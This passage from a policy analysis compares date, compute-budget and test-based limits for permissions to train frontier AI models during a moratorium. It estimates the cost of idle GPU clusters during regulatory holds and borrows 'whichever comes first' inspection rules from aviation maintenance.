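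| Hardware fault | Tightens | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| More post-training | Loosens | Loosens | Tests may come too late, but can still detect the new abilities |

With twice the chips, the developer performs 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The compute budget still allows 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the developer uses up by day 45. The tests come at the same levels of effective compute, but officials have 17 days instead of 35 between the tests at 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶.

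**Better algorithms.** Algorithms improve roughly threefold a year on the middle estimates, so a developer that waited a year for its chips could start with a threefold gain. The date and the budget would stay the same, but on day 90 the model would be as good as one that had taken 9.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods. The tests would happen earlier, on days 4, 15 and 62, but only if the regulator knew the size of the gain, which the developer has a reason to understate. If the developer reported a twofold gain, the test meant for 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would happen on day 23, when the true figure was already 2.4 × 10²⁶.

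**A hardware fault.** Under the calendar limit, the developer gets 60 days of training and 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third less than planned. It would need 75% more chips to catch up in the 40 days after the repair. It would more likely ask for an extension, which officials would find hard to refuse because the developer had done nothing wrong. Under a compute budget, the developer finishes a month late.

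**More post-training.** Suppose the developer stops pretraining after 45 days and spends the other 45 on reinforcement learning. If every FLOP counts, the developer reaches each limit when it did before, though the model may be considerably more capable. (OpenAI's o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss from pretraining.) If only pretraining counts, the total stops growing on day 45 at just under 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, barely short of the next test. Unless a date limit ended the run, the developer could then continue post-training indefinitely without using more of its budget or facing another test.

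### What idle chips cost

A hold, meaning a stop while the regulator decides, is expensive because the developer pays for the chips even when they are idle. No single price applies, because two companies may pay very different rates for the same capacity without knowing it, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*.

The invented cluster is close to 100,000 H100s, so H100 rents apply. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed deals in mid-October and, from a different sample, a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The trading platform Ornn put the price at $3.28 in September, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The cloud provider Nebius raised its list price to $4.50, effective 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

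| H100 price | Per chip-hour | 100,000 chips for a day | 30-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed deals, mid-October | $2.74 | $6.6 million | $197 million |
| Ornn, 7 September | $3.28 | $7.9 million | $236 million |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October | $3.53 | $8.5 million | $254 million |
| Nebius list price, from 1 October | $4.50 | $10.8 million | $324 million |

A company renting this many chips would probably pay something nearer the top row. Newer chips cost more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, though a developer would need fewer of them for the same run.

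Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared data centre deals in the financial newsletter *Adding It Up* and found that customers on contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price. If the same discount applied to these H100s, a day's hold would cost the developer about $1.6 million to $3.3 million.

### Thirty days against ninety

Thirty days is a common length for an official review. The FDA has 30 days to object to a new drug trial, and Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report. In the illustration, that is a third of the 90-day run. Reviews on days 12 and 46 would extend the run to 150 days and add $395 million to a rental bill of $592 million, at the prices of completed deals.

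Waiting takes up a larger share of the schedule as clusters grow. With twice the chips, the developer trains for 45 days and waits for 60, at $13 million a day. Reviews of 96 hours, like the one at Vermont Yankee, would be far less of a burden, since two of them would add eight days and about $53 million to the original plan.

The regulator could avoid the cost by letting training continue during the review, but the result would soon be out of date. By the end of a 30-day review of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, training would have reached 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 3.6 times as much, and would be close to the next test. During a four-day review, training compute would grow by about a third. That might be tolerable early in a run if the model had done badly on the dangerous tasks and the regulator could still order an immediate stop.

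### Other work for the chips

A developer could use the otherwise idle chips to serve customers with its existing models or run safety tests, or it could rent them out. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that running models whose weights anyone can download provides paid work even for older chips, since the cheapest suitable open-weight models complete a task for about a fifth of what comparable closed models cost. Ornn runs a market in computing power, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the H100's price rose in the summer, which is consistent with it.

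If the developer recovered 60 per cent of the market rent, a 30-day hold would cost $79 million instead of $197 million. It may not manage that. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, although EconoTimes' late-November figures showed H100 prices rising again that week. Finding customers for 100,000 chips at short notice, for only a month, would be difficult in any market. A developer with a big business of its own has an advantage because it can move its customers onto the idle chips and rent less capacity elsewhere.

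These prices also come from a market without a moratorium. A moratorium would end much of the demand for training chips, so rents would probably fall. The developer would then recover less by renting out the cluster, but a new exemption holder would also pay less for it.

An inspector can tell that a cluster has stopped if its power consumption has collapsed, but a cluster serving customers looks much like one that is still training, so the inspector would need the job logs to tell the two apart. The developer could also use the hold to improve its algorithms, so the regulator should list the work permitted during it.

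### Whichever comes first

Since each measure fails under a different change, a drafter could use all three and end the permission at whichever limit comes first. The developer would have to stop at 90 days, at 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or at any test that officials had not yet approved.

Aircraft maintenance has worked this way for decades. The eCFR's *§ 91.409 Inspections* requires most small aircraft in the United States to have been inspected within the past 12 calendar months and, if they carry paying passengers, also within the past 100 hours of flying. An air taxi that flies 600 hours a year reaches the hour limit about every two months, while one that flies 60 hours a year reaches the calendar limit first. Operators of larger aircraft on their own inspection programmes may schedule the work by flying time, calendar time, number of operations, or any combination of these.

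For example, during assembly of Airbus A320-family aircraft, a supplier damaged a part that supports the main landing gear. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, warned that fatigue could eventually make the structure fail. Airways (2026), an aviation magazine, reported that in September 2026 the FAA ordered repeated inspections at least every 500 flight cycles or 1,000 flight hours, whichever comes first. A flight cycle is one take-off and landing. An aircraft making six 1.5-hour flights a day reaches 500 cycles after about 83 days, with only 750 hours flown. One making two five-hour flights a day reaches 1,000 hours after 100 days, with only 200 cycles.

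Engineers count both landings and time in the air because they strain the structure in different ways. Months matter too, since metal can corrode in a parked aircraft. An FAA directive on Diamond aircraft, reproduced on frtracker.app, calls for an inspection after 200 hours or 12 months, and then at intervals of no more than 210 hours or 13 months, whichever comes first in each case.

The intervals can also depend on how an operator uses the aircraft. For Airbus A330s and A340s that were at least five years old in September 2007, Flight International reported repeat intervals that varied with type, model and permitted weight. The strictest, 200 cycles or 400 hours, covered certain China Southern A340s that could make short, heavy flights between Chengdu and Lhasa. A regulator of training runs could similarly require more frequent tests for a general assistant than for a protein model of the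 same size.

### Overruns and carried-over counts

An exemption could also copy two details from the aviation rules. A pilot may exceed the 100 hours by up to 10 while flying to a place that can do the inspection, but the extra time comes off the next 100. Some programmes set a separate tolerance for each counter. Learjet 35 operators, according to AviationPros' *Inspection Frequency Tolerances*, may do the work up to two weeks, 25 flight hours or 25 landings early or late, depending on which counter controls the inspection.

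The limit also needs to allow a small overrun, because the developer may want to reach its next saved checkpoint before stopping. Allowing an extra ten per cent of the budget would be far too generous, as it would add nine days of training in the illustration. Six hours would be enough for most developers and would use 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 0.3 per cent of the budget. The regulator could deduct any overrun from the developer's next permission.

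An operator who switches inspection programmes also has to carry over the hours, months and cycles from the old one. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could get a new exemption on day 91 and restart all three counts with the same model. Four exemptions in a row would add up to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The FLOP count should therefore carry over with the weights, and any new test should take account of the earlier results.

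### The combined rule in the illustration

With all three limits in force, the original run has tests on days 12 and 46 and ends on day 90. With twice the chips, the compute budget ends it on day 45. With better algorithms, the developer must also pass the test at 6.4 × 10²⁶, on day 62. After a hardware fault, the calendar limit ends the run on day 90 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the regulator's count left out post-training, the calendar limit would still end the run.

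This works only if the drafter decides what the 90 days include. Suppose they include the time taken by 30-day reviews. The developer stops for review on day 12, resumes on day 42, and reaches the next test on day 76. The permission expires on day 90, during the second review and after 46 days of training, even if the model would have passed. A regulator could end any run this way by reviewing slowly.

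It would be fairer to stop the clock while officials have the test results and keep it running during the developer's own breakdowns. The original run would then end on day 150. Officials would still need a final deadline, perhaps day 180, so that a series of delays could not keep an old approval in force for a year.

### Gaps that remain

Under the original plan, nobody tests the model after day 46, although its total training nearly doubles before the run ends. The developer ends up with a finished model that no outsider has examined, and its engineers can start using it immediately. Closing this gap requires one more test when the permission ends, whichever limit ends it, and keeping the weights locked until the result arrives.

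Counting all FLOP doesn't fully deal with post-training either. The developer can still use the same number of FLOP where they add the most dangerous abilities, and a sudden gain might appear a week after a test. Under the combined rule, a developer can no longer gain much by buying chips or waiting, so it has more reason to look for improvements that none of the three limits measures. The most obvious is more reinforcement learning, followed by better ways of using the model after training has stopped.

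Combining three limits doesn't solve the problem of poor tests or of secret runs on chips the regulator doesn't know about. It also creates more ways to stop a harmless run, because the developer has to stay within all three. For example, if the regulator overestimates the gain from algorithms, the tests come too early and the developer pays for unnecessary holds.

### The extra burden

The FAA estimates that each inspection of the A320 part costs $255 per aircraft, or $7,395 for all 29 affected US-registered aircraft, according to Airways. At that price, frequent inspections are easy to justify. If mechanics find a fault, the airline must refer it to Airbus before the aircraft flies again. Holding a training run for review in the same way costs millions of dollars a day, so the length of the review matters much more than the number of counters.

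A date costs almost nothing, and the developer already tracks its FLOP, although an auditor has to check the count. A regulator that already requires tests can therefore add a date and a compute budget cheaply, but adding tests to a permission that has only a date and a budget costs the regulator and the developer much more. Officials also need testers ready on a day they can't fix far in advance, because doubling the chips moves the day-46 test to day 23.

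The limits would have to suit the size of the run. The drug company, with its budget of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a rented cluster of 1,000 of the same chips, would need 145 days to use up its budget. Limits designed for a frontier developer would stop it after 90 days at 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far short of a test at 4 × 10²⁵, so it would face a calendar limit and no tests. A drafter could instead place the tests at fixed shares of each holder's own budget, such as a quarter, a half and the end. A hold would cost the company less than it would cost a frontier developer, since 1,000 idle H100s cost about $66,000 a day.
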